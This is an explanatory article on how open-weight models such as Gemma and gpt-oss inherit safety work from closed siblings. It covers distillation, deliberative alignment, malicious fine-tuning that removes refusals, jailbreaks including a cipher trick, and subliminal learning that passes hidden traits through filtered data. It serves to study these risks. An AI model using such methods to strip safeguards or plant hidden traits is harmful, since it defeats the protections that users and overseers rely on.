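# How much open AI models inherit from the safety work on their closed siblings

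## What a safety pipeline contains and which parts an open model can reuse

Several AI companies sell access to closed language models, which customers can reach only through the company's apps or programming interface, and also publish smaller models that anyone can download and run. Google has Gemini (closed) and Gemma (open), and OpenAI has the models behind ChatGPT (closed) and a pair called gpt-oss (open). Both companies train and test their closed models so that they will not help with tasks such as building a weapon, and both reuse some of this work when they make the open ones. How the open model benefits depends on which parts of the work the company reuses, because the parts do different things.

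A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next, and training adjusts them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Being "open source" in the strict sense requires more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that the standard definition requires. Outsiders who want to know what shaped an open model therefore depend mostly on what its developer chooses to publish. A closed sibling is a proprietary model from the same developer, and the flagship is the developer's most capable closed model at the time.

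Developers build a model in two steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, picking up facts and skills along the way. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for good ones. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on their own data. A refusal is when the model declines a request, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

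### The four stages

A safety pipeline is the sequence of filtering, training, testing and protection that a model passes through on its way to users. Developers start by running automatic filters over the pre-training text and removing what the filters flag. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered a dataset of trillions of tokens for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes filtering pre-training data to lower the risk of unsafe output, then filtering post-training examples to remove toxic answers and certain personal information. Filtering limits what a model knows but does little about how it handles the knowledge it has.

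Safety training changes a model's behaviour during post-training. The developer writes a policy and trains the model until its answers conform. Google's policy for Gemma covers child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to recall and reason about written safety policies before it answers. It also trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy when instructions conflict, with system messages taking priority over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Safety training can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and teach the model to withhold it, which is why jailbreaks are possible.

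The next stage is evaluation, which covers two properties that are easily confused. The first is how the model behaves. Testers send it harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share that get a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer, but testers also count needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. The second property is what the model could do for someone who had already got past its refusals. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether it could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of danger at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. Under its rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and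 AI self-improvement, and defines a level called High for each. Red teams, people who attack a model as an adversary would, supply evidence on both properties.

An evaluation does not change a model's weights. Its effect depends on what the developer does next, such as training the model further, delaying its release or deciding not to release it.

The last stage adds system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the weights of a model in service: classifiers that screen prompts and answers, monitoring, account bans, and fixes that the company ships after somebody finds a hole. A flagship model's safety can depend heavily on them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to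 exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for the release.

An open model has no surrounding safeguards unless whoever runs it builds them. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems. The Gemma Team ran its safety tests on Gemma 4 with safety filters switched off, which is the right condition for a model that other people will run without Google's filters. An open model can therefore reuse something from three of the four stages, while the fourth mostly stays on the company's servers.

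### Gemma, gpt-oss and their closed siblings

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the larger model performs close to o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model, and that both were built using techniques informed by o3 and other internal systems. Google released Gemma 4, its current open family, in the first half of 2026, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced the 12-billion-parameter model on 3 June. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes the family as built from the same technology as Gemini. Both gpt-oss and Gemma 4 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

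| Model | Total parameters | Active or effective parameters | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 60.8 GiB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 12.8 GiB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 19.2 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 16.2 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 7.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.3 GB |
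| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion | 2.3 billion | 0.8 GB |

Both gpt-oss models and Gemma 4 26B-A4B are "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so most of their parameters are unused at any one step. For the two smallest Gemma models, the "effective" count excludes large lookup tables. The last column matters most for safety, because the largest of these models runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card and any of them would fit on a cheap memory stick.

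Small models can also be capable. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, the Gemma Team reports a rating of 1451 for Gemma 4 31B in June 2026, against 1508 for the leading closed model. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer the leader in about 58 of 100 comparisons. The gap is wider on harder tests, but many people will use a model this good at conversation.

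As of early December 2026, these appear to be the newest general-purpose open models from either company. The open models released since then are specialised. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026), published at the start of December, describes a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. OpenAI's additions include gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that sorts messages according to a safety policy the user supplies (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), and a small model that finds and redacts personal information (LLM Reference, *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's list of releases names no open model in its entries from late September to early November 2026.

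OpenAI's closed models have advanced a long way since it released gpt-oss. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) covered the newest proprietary pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, fifteen months after gpt-oss. Gpt-oss could inherit only the safety work OpenAI had done by mid-2025. Better safety training that the company has developed since then does not improve the copies people have already downloaded.

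### What "inherit" can mean

A developer can reuse at least five different parts of a closed model's safety work in its open sibling, each without the others.

The most literal form of inheritance is copied behaviour. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's refusals can learn to refuse the same kinds of requests, but it may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

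A developer can instead reuse the flagship's training method on the open model. The open model is then never trained on the flagship's answers, and a smaller model may benefit less from the same method. The two models can still behave alike, so similarity is poor evidence that one was trained on the other's answers. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning (training by reward) similar to what it used for o3, and says this is why gpt-oss has a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT.

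Open models can also reuse data filters. OpenAI built filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, and reused them on the training text for gpt-oss. As a result, gpt-oss was not trained on the documents they removed.

A company can reuse its evaluation tools and staff without adding anything to the open model's weights. It already has the test questions, the grading software and a red team that knows where models tend to fail, and it uses them to test the open model.

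The remaining possibility is that a developer tests the closed flagship, finds it below some threshold of danger, and infers that the weaker open sibling must be below it as well. This doesn't require testing the open model. The conclusion depends on the open model being weaker in every way that matters, and staying weaker after someone fine-tunes it.

The flagship's red team can test a model that has inherited nothing from the flagship. Suppose a company trains a small model from scratch on unfiltered text, with no teacher and no safety training, then has the flagship's red team test it for two weeks. The testers do excellent work and report an attack success rate of 60 percent. If the company publishes the model anyway, it can truthfully advertise that the flagship's red team tested it, but the model has learned nothing from the flagship because the testing didn't change its weights. Conversely,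 a student distilled from a careful teacher might refuse nearly everything the teacher refuses, even if no red team ever tested it.

The Gemma Team writes that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". This describes how Gemma 4 was tested, though a reader could easily take it as a claim about how well it scored. It also leaves open whether any Gemini model was used to train Gemma 4. The team does report "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes, but it gives no rates, so readers can't compare the result with a figure for Gemini.

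### No recall after release

After releasing a closed model, a company can still retrain it, tighten a classifier or cut off a customer. It loses that control over the model once it publishes the weights. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests because, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who leads research at the company, also said that "this one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

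Open models are downloaded too widely to be recalled. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced on 20 August that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Some people will have downloaded it more than once, but each download creates a copy, and many copies will be on machines that Google cannot see. According to OpenAI's support pages, its open models are also designed to run on infrastructure that the user controls. If a researcher discovers a jailbreak after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep running the old one.

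Retraining is the other half of the problem. People routinely fine-tune open models, and often choose an open model for that reason. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard this way. But fine-tuning on different data can also remove a model's refusals, after which an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI warns in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or "directly optimize for harm", and that the company could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access. It therefore had its own staff retrain gpt-oss-120b as a well-resourced attacker might, to find out how dangerous the model could become. This test is called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also examined marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add to what existing open models already made possible.

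So the developer of an open model has to get the first three stages right by release, for every later user and for modifications it has not thought of. OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss against the rival models and fine-tuning methods of August 2025, but people will still be able to use the same files with the methods of 2027. A company that spends too little on the safety of a closed product can spend more when problems appear, whereas later spending on an open model protects only the people who choose to download the next version.

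## Safety behaviour copied from a teacher model: Gemini and Gemma

If a company's flagship model already refuses harmful requests, the easiest way to make an open sibling refuse them may be to train it to imitate the flagship, which can generate as many example refusals as the developer wants. Google has trained Gemma models partly by imitation since Gemma 2 in 2024, so Gemma is the obvious place to look for this kind of inheritance. But a student model learns only from the examples in its training, so a developer can easily copy the teacher's abilities without its safety behaviour.

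### How a student learns one token

Ordinary pre-training pushes a model toward the one token that actually came next in a document. Distillation replaces that single right answer with the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens that could have come next. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, as:

L = −Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

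Here c is the text so far, x is a candidate for the next token, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to that candidate. The sum runs over all candidates. The loss is high when the student assigns low probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability.

Google adopted the method to make small models more capable. In one test by the Gemma Team, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when it learned from the text alone, and 67.7 when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

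Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so using the teacher's probability for every token at every position in trillions of tokens of text would take a lot of computing resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a shortcut. At each position, the team samples 256 tokens, with a better chance of selection for tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability. It sets the teacher's probability for every other token to zero and rescales the remaining 256 probabilities to add up to one. The student trains on the loss above (known as cross-entropy), with these rescaled probabilities as its target.

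Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account. The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of the reply, using three sampled tokens instead of 256.

| First token | Teacher | Teacher, rescaled | Student before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help with that") | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Sorry" | 0.135 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
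| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

The teacher gives the three sampled tokens a combined probability of 0.90, and dividing each by 0.90 produces the rescaled column. With natural logarithms, the student's loss at this position is:

−(0.80 × ln 0.20 + 0.15 × ln 0.05 + 0.05 × ln 0.50) ≈ 1.77

The loss would fall to about 0.61 if the student matched the target exactly. It can't reach zero because the teacher gives probability to more than one token. Training moves the student's raw score for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. The difference is +0.60 for "I", +0.10 for "Sorry", −0.45 for "Sure" and −0.25 for everything else combined. After enough updates, the student will usually open its reply to this prompt with a refusal. The same calculation applies to each later token.

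A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers. If the teacher happened to write "I", the student would learn to raise the probability of "I" and lower that of every other token, including "Sorry", which was also a good way to begin a refusal. Training on probabilities gives the student more information per token, but it also passes on the teacher's lapses. In the example, the target gives "Sure" a 5 percent chance, so a student that matched it would start one reply in twenty that way.

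### What Google has published about the teacher

Google used distillation at two points in making Gemma 3, the first being pre-training, which used 14 trillion tokens for the 27-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the smallest. Pre-training text contains few examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, so this stage probably passed on knowledge and language skills much more than refusals.

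The second point was post-training, when Gemma 3 learned from what Google DeepMind calls "a large IT teacher". IT means instruction-tuned, so the teacher had already learned to act as an assistant. This is where Gemma could have copied refusals. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Gemma for helpfulness, maths, coding and other skills, and for avoiding harmful answers. The team also says it used example answers and human feedback to steer the model away from undesirable behaviour. Google's published safety results are for the finished model, so outsiders can't tell how much of Gemma 3's caution came from the teacher and how much from the rewards.

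The team also removed "mistaken self-identification data" from the post-training examples. Distillation can introduce this error, because a student model that copies its teacher's outputs may also give the teacher's name as its own.

Google DeepMind does not name the teacher in the Gemma 3 report, but it describes Gemma 3 as "codesigned" with the Gemini models. It also gave Gemma 3 the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as Gemini 2.0. When a teacher and student share a tokenizer, the developer can compare their probabilities position by position, as in the example above. Either Gemini or a larger Gemma would therefore have been a convenient teacher.

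In the Gemma 2 report, Google DeepMind mentions "our target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma taught the 9-billion-parameter one. Google trained that 27B model from scratch. For Gemma 3, it distilled every size, including the largest, so the 27B version presumably learned from a model bigger than any Gemma that Google had released. The team also found that a larger teacher works better than a smaller one when training is long, as Gemma's is. Gemma 3's most likely teacher is a Gemini model, but the evidence is circumstantial.

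Less is public about Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes both pre-training and post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's. It names the new thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, as a significant difference in post-training. The report doesn't describe any distillation or mention a teacher. It's reasonable to guess that Google distilled Gemma 4 too, but readers can't tell from the report which model it learned from or whether its training included that model's refusals.

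Gemma 2 also learned from a larger model indirectly, through reinforcement learning. Google scored Gemma 2's answers with a reward model about ten times its size. A student model can learn a larger model's standards from such scores without being trained on any answers the larger model wrote.

### Copying the skill and losing the refusals

Distillation corrects a student only at the points in the text where training compares it with the teacher. If the training prompts are all recipes and maths problems, the loss contains no information about how the teacher handles a request for a weapon. The student's behaviour on such requests then depends on its earlier training and on how the new training generalises. A student that already refuses them can become less likely to do so, because the new training examples all show compliance.

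Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, studied an extreme version of this. They trained a student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta, on 25,000 answers that the teacher, a medical model called Meditron-7B, gave to harmless medical questions. The student closely imitated the teacher's medical answers, but it gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 66 percent for the teacher and 46 percent for the student before this training.

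The teacher is a poor source of safety because it fails on two-thirds of harmful prompts, and the test suite has only 50 hand-written prompts. The experiment is still informative because the student ended up less safe than both of the models it came from. Copying the teacher's flaws perfectly would have raised the student's failure rate to only 66 percent.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with safer models, described in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into the 2-billion-parameter version, and did the same with pairs of models from Llama and Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The students had already been through safety training. The prompts came from a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, and the loss gave equal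 weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

The researchers tested whether the prompt format mattered. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, which adds markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The researchers trained one group of student models with the template and another on the same text without it. They then tested both groups with the template, as most users would run them.

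| Student | Safety test | Attack success rate before distillation | After, without chat template | After, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

Training Gemma with the chat template on harmless data, using a safety-trained teacher from the same family, more than tripled its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench. Training it on the same data without a teacher raised the rate to 53.18 percent, so the teacher made almost no difference in the chat format. On HarmBench, the Llama student's attack success rate was higher with a teacher (39.75 percent) than without one (22.50 percent).

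Budathoki and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. Earlier research had found that a chat model's activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts along a particular direction, which helps to control refusals. After distillation with the chat template, Gemma's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the original (1 would mean no change), and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it had shrunk by about half. After distillation without the template, the similarity was 0.99 and the gap had barely changed. The researchers suggest that training on harmless chats overwrites associations between the chat markers and refusing.

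Their results fit poorly with their conclusion that the student's format causes most of the harm. When only the student used the chat template, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.33 percent, slightly lower than when neither model used it. The large increase appeared only when both models used the template, which is how a developer would normally set them up.

Leaving out the template during training is also a weak defence for an open model, because whoever runs the model chooses the format. When the researchers tested without the chat template, the Gemma student trained without it gave harmful answers to 40.99 percent of the SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 19.92 percent for the original model. Distillation also raised this student's instruction-following score only from 22.35 to 23.63, while the student trained with the template reached 30.18.

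In both experiments, the training data contained almost no refusals. Google, by contrast, can have its teacher model answer harmful prompts and include those answers in the student's training data. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried roughly this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, and their student models still became less safe.

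Researchers collected answers from o1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on these answers and tested the results on 3,150 different prompts, on which o1-mini had an attack success rate of 3.1 percent. After training, the attack success rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, from 5.7 to 8.3 percent for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 percent for Llama 3 8B. The change for Llama was not statistically significant. The increase for Gemma held up across repeated runs, which averaged 19.7 percent.

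Zhang and colleagues suspect that several causes compounded one another. They give most weight to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases what a model learned before. The students also got worse at maths, which fits this explanation. The researchers think the students may also have magnified o1-mini's occasional lapses. Finally, many of o1-mini's safe answers were not simple refusals. The researchers had another model sort them, and it classed 57.2 percent as simple refusals and 33.1 percent as "boundary" answers, which engage with a sensitive subject while staying on the safe side. A large model can discuss the history of a war crime without helping anyone commit one, but a small model trained on such answers may learn to engage with the subject without learning to judge where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, the attack success rate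 fell for two of the models.

A developer therefore can't assume that a better-behaved teacher produces a better-behaved student. OpenAI's model handled these prompts well partly because of a difficult skill, and imitation may have passed on the style of its answers more easily than that skill.

All three experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small set of additional ones. Two of the three also started from finished chat models. Google distils Gemma while building it and then adds reinforcement learning, so Gemma could be much safer than the student models in these experiments. The experiments still show that Google has to check Gemma's safety, because distillation can make a model less safe as well as safer.

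### When the student writes and the teacher corrects

Training on a teacher's answers has another weakness, because models write a reply one token at a time. Suppose the student in the email example begins with "Sure, here's". A good teacher would almost never write those words in response to such a request, so its answers teach the student how to continue a refusal but not how to recover once it has started to comply.

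On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the reply. The teacher then computes probabilities for the next token at each position in that reply. If the student has generated "Sure, here's", the teacher can put most of its probability on words that turn the reply into a refusal. Off-policy distillation instead trains the student on text that the teacher generated.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared the two approaches. For the on-policy version they used a different loss, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

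D = Σ P_S(x) · log(P_S(x) / P_T(x))

This loss weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's, so it is most sensitive to tokens that the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one. If the student's probabilities for the three tokens in the earlier table are rescaled to add up to one, "Sure" has a probability of 0.67 for the student and 0.05 for the teacher, and it contributes 1.73 to the loss. The other two tokens contribute small negative amounts, which brings the total to about 1.38. Training on this loss would therefore mainly make the student less likely to say "Sure". Shang and colleagues applied it to the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position.

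Shang and colleagues used SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher, a small model that other researchers had trained for safety from the start. Those researchers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages in its pre-training text to make them safer, and turned the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. Shang and colleagues call the result "native safety". Models like this keep much more of their caution when they are fine-tuned later, but SafeLM is weak at most other things, with an average accuracy of 27 percent on four general tests.

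The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, was a conventional model of the same size. The researchers tried several ways of making it safe, then fine-tuned each version on grade-school maths problems and measured how much less safe it became. Every version also received the same ordinary safety post-training. The attack success rates are averages over four tests.

| Version | Before maths fine-tuning | After | Rise in points |
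|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |
| Student with ordinary safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| Student distilled on-policy from a teacher with ordinary safety post-training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |
| Student distilled off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |
| Student distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |

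Before the fine-tuning, every version looked safe, and a developer who tested only then would have seen little difference between them. Afterwards, only the student that had learned on-policy from SafeLM was clearly safer than the baseline, which had no teacher. The off-policy student was slightly worse than the baseline, even though it had also learned from SafeLM. The on-policy student also kept its general ability, with an average accuracy of 48 percent, so it gained much of SafeLM's caution without SafeLM's weakness in other areas.

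Examples from partway through training illustrate the problem with prefixes. The researchers asked the student for a list of tools for scraping email addresses. After 250 training steps it apologised, then described some popular tools anyway. After 500 steps it refused and named no tools.

SafeLM could also teach larger models from another family, though less well. After the maths fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student had an attack success rate of 11.86 percent, compared with 16.66 percent for the same model without the teacher. Llama and SafeLM split text into different tokens, so the researchers had to match up the tokens before comparing probabilities. When they did this crudely with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the student did worse than one with no teacher. Google would avoid this problem if it distilled Gemini into Gemma, because the two share a tokenizer.

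Fine-tuning on harmful data removed the student's protection. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the fine-tuning data, the distilled student's attack success rate was 51.0 percent, against 57.4 percent for the baseline. At a fifth or more, the two rates no longer differed. The teacher, SafeLM, was still at 23.2 percent when a fifth of the data was harmful, so the student had inherited only part of its teacher's resistance.

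Google appears to use on-policy distillation, the better of the two procedures. The Gemma 2 report describes distillation "on the student's distribution", and the Gemma 3 report cites the same method. The teacher is more of a concern. Most current models get their refusals mainly from post-training, and in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, a teacher of that kind gave the student no lasting benefit. If Gemma's teacher was similar, Gemma may refuse well at release but lose that behaviour under fine-tuning as quickly as a model with no teacher. The experiment included only one safety-pretrained teacher, which was tiny compared with any Gemini model, so the result gives Google a reason to run the test on Gemma but doesn't predict the outcome.

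### Traits that nobody meant to copy

A student model can also learn things the developer never intended to teach. Google filters its training examples for those that are easy to spot, such as a wrong name or a toxic phrase. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described unintended learning that filters can't catch, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a student model on 10,000 of these sequences, without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats unusually often.

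Cloud and colleagues found that this works as long as the teacher and student share a base model, a condition that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also gives in its summary of their work. They attribute this to the two models starting with the same weights. The small change in weights that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes the numbers it produces. When a student with the same starting weights trains on those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it comes to favour cats too. If the student started with different weights, training on the same numbers would move them in an unrelated direction.

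If that condition always held, a hidden quirk in Gemini should not pass to Gemma, since a Gemma model is a different size from its teacher and presumably starts from different weights. The risk would be greater when people use one fine-tuned copy of Gemma to generate training data for another, because those two models share a base. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

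They also found that the effect is fragile and depends on the rank used in LoRA, a setting that controls how many additional weights the student trains. With a teacher that favoured wolves, a Qwen student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4 percent of the time at the rank that produced the strongest effect, up from 8.9 percent before training. At the highest rank the figure was 10.3 percent, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Even at the rank with the strongest effect, the figure fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the system prompt that the student had trained with. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by another group, also found the effect only with low-rank training. A company that trains all the weights of its open model therefore seems to face little risk from this effect.

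*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) makes that less certain. The researchers trained students on the teacher's probabilities over text the student had written (on-policy distillation). Preferences still passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The researchers also produced the effect while training all the weights of the small model Pythia-160M, which conflicts with the claim that the effect depends on LoRA.

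The difference may depend on how much the training data reveals about the teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model on a numerical task, then trained students on its answers to unrelated prompts after filtering out digits and words connected with the task. One student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens, with the filtered ones removed and the rest rescaled. It partly learned the hidden task, with an average error of 3.73, compared with 1.05 for the teacher. Another student trained only on the tokens the teacher wrote. Its error was 5.88, worse than giving the average answer every time.

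Google trains Gemma 3 on a teacher model's rescaled probabilities for 256 tokens, and the Gemma reports point to on-policy distillation in post-training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used a similar method, training students on the teacher's probabilities, and found that preferences passed between different models. The original condition that teacher and student share a base is therefore weak reassurance. Transfer between different models does seem to be harder. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) trained students on written answers and found it substantially weaker than transfer within one model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same one. None of this establishes that a hidden trait has passed from Gemini to Gemma, but a developer can't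 rule it out by reading the training data.

### Distress in Gemma and Gemini

Gemini and Gemma share one visible trait. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested models by giving them puzzles, repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong, and scoring the replies for frustration. According to the researchers' summary, Gemma and Gemini reliably produced replies that read like distress. Strong signs of distress appeared in 35 percent of responses from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but in less than 1 percent of responses from every model tested outside the two Google families.

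Distillation from Gemini would produce this pattern, but other explanations also fit. Google makes both families, and they may share training data, reward models and guidelines for human raters. The researchers found that post-training increased the behaviour in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and in OLMo, another open family. That points to the stage where Gemma learned from its instruction-tuned teacher, but that stage also included reinforcement learning. To separate the causes, someone would have to train Gemma with and without the teacher, and only Google can do that.

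The trait is also less exclusive to Google than the headline figures suggest. In an appendix, *Gemma Needs Help* compares Gemma with Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal over five rounds of rejection. Both models became steadily more frustrated, though Phi less intensely, so a model can evidently develop some of this behaviour without a Google teacher.

The behaviour took little training to remove. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 280 pairs of answers to maths problems, with one answer in each pair marked as preferable, and the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. Gemma 4 also seems to have less of the problem. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, researchers measured the internal activity of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 and found that Gemma 4 stayed much closer to its pattern in a neutral conversation about coding. Google trained Gemma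 4 by a recipe similar to Gemma 3's, so even if Gemma 3 did get this trait from its teacher, that general recipe did not reproduce it at full strength.

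## A safety training method carried over: deliberative alignment in gpt-oss

Google trained Gemma partly on a teacher model's outputs. In describing gpt-oss, OpenAI puts more emphasis on deliberative alignment, a training method it had developed for its closed reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and deliberative alignment trains them to consider the company's written safety policies as they do so.

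### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, by Melody Guan and colleagues, introduced the method in December 2024. Earlier methods used safety policies only to decide which example answers were good, so the model never saw the policies and had to infer the rules from many examples. Deliberative alignment instead trains the model on text that discusses the rules.

Suppose a user writes, "I've lost the key to my own filing cabinet. How can I open it without wrecking it?" The request is harmless but resembles one for help with a burglary. This example uses OpenAI's steps with an invented policy and invented replies.

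1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, using no safety data. This model would explain how to open anyone's cabinet.
2. Every training prompt has a label for its safety category. The cabinet question falls under illicit behaviour, so the system inserts the policy for that category ahead of the question. Suppose the policy forbids instructions for breaking into other people's property but allows help with the user's own.
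3. The model writes several replies, each with reasoning and an answer. In the first, it reasons that the rule concerns other people's property and the user owns this cabinet, then suggests ordering a replacement key or calling a locksmith. In the second, it refuses because the question is about opening a lock. In the third, it helps, then adds tips for opening a colleague's cabinet unnoticed.
4. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the replies. The third breaks the policy, and the second refuses something the policy allows, so only the first gets a high score and stays in the dataset.
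5. The system deletes the policy from the prompt, leaving the question, the reasoning and the answer.
6. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on many such examples.

The deletion in step 5 makes the model learn the policy. Call the question x, the policy s, the reasoning r and the answer a. In step 3, the model draws its reply from P(r, a | x, s), the probability of a reply given both the question and the policy. In step 6, training minimises −log P(r, a | x), which doesn't include the policy. To give a high probability to reasoning about a rule that isn't in the prompt, the model must have stored something about that rule in its weights.

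During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers further prompts without the policy, and a judge that has the policy scores its answers. If the user now asks about a neighbour's cabinet, the model should recall the same rule and decline.

Deliberative alignment requires written policies, prompts sorted by category and a judge model, but no example answers written by hand. A company that has built the policies, prompts and judge model for its flagship can reuse them on an open model for little more than the cost of computing.

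OpenAI first reported results for o1, its first reasoning model, comparing it with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreaks, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The o1 models resisted more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. In one example, a user used a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for a payment method that police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. The model decoded the request in its chain of thought, recognised the trick and refused.

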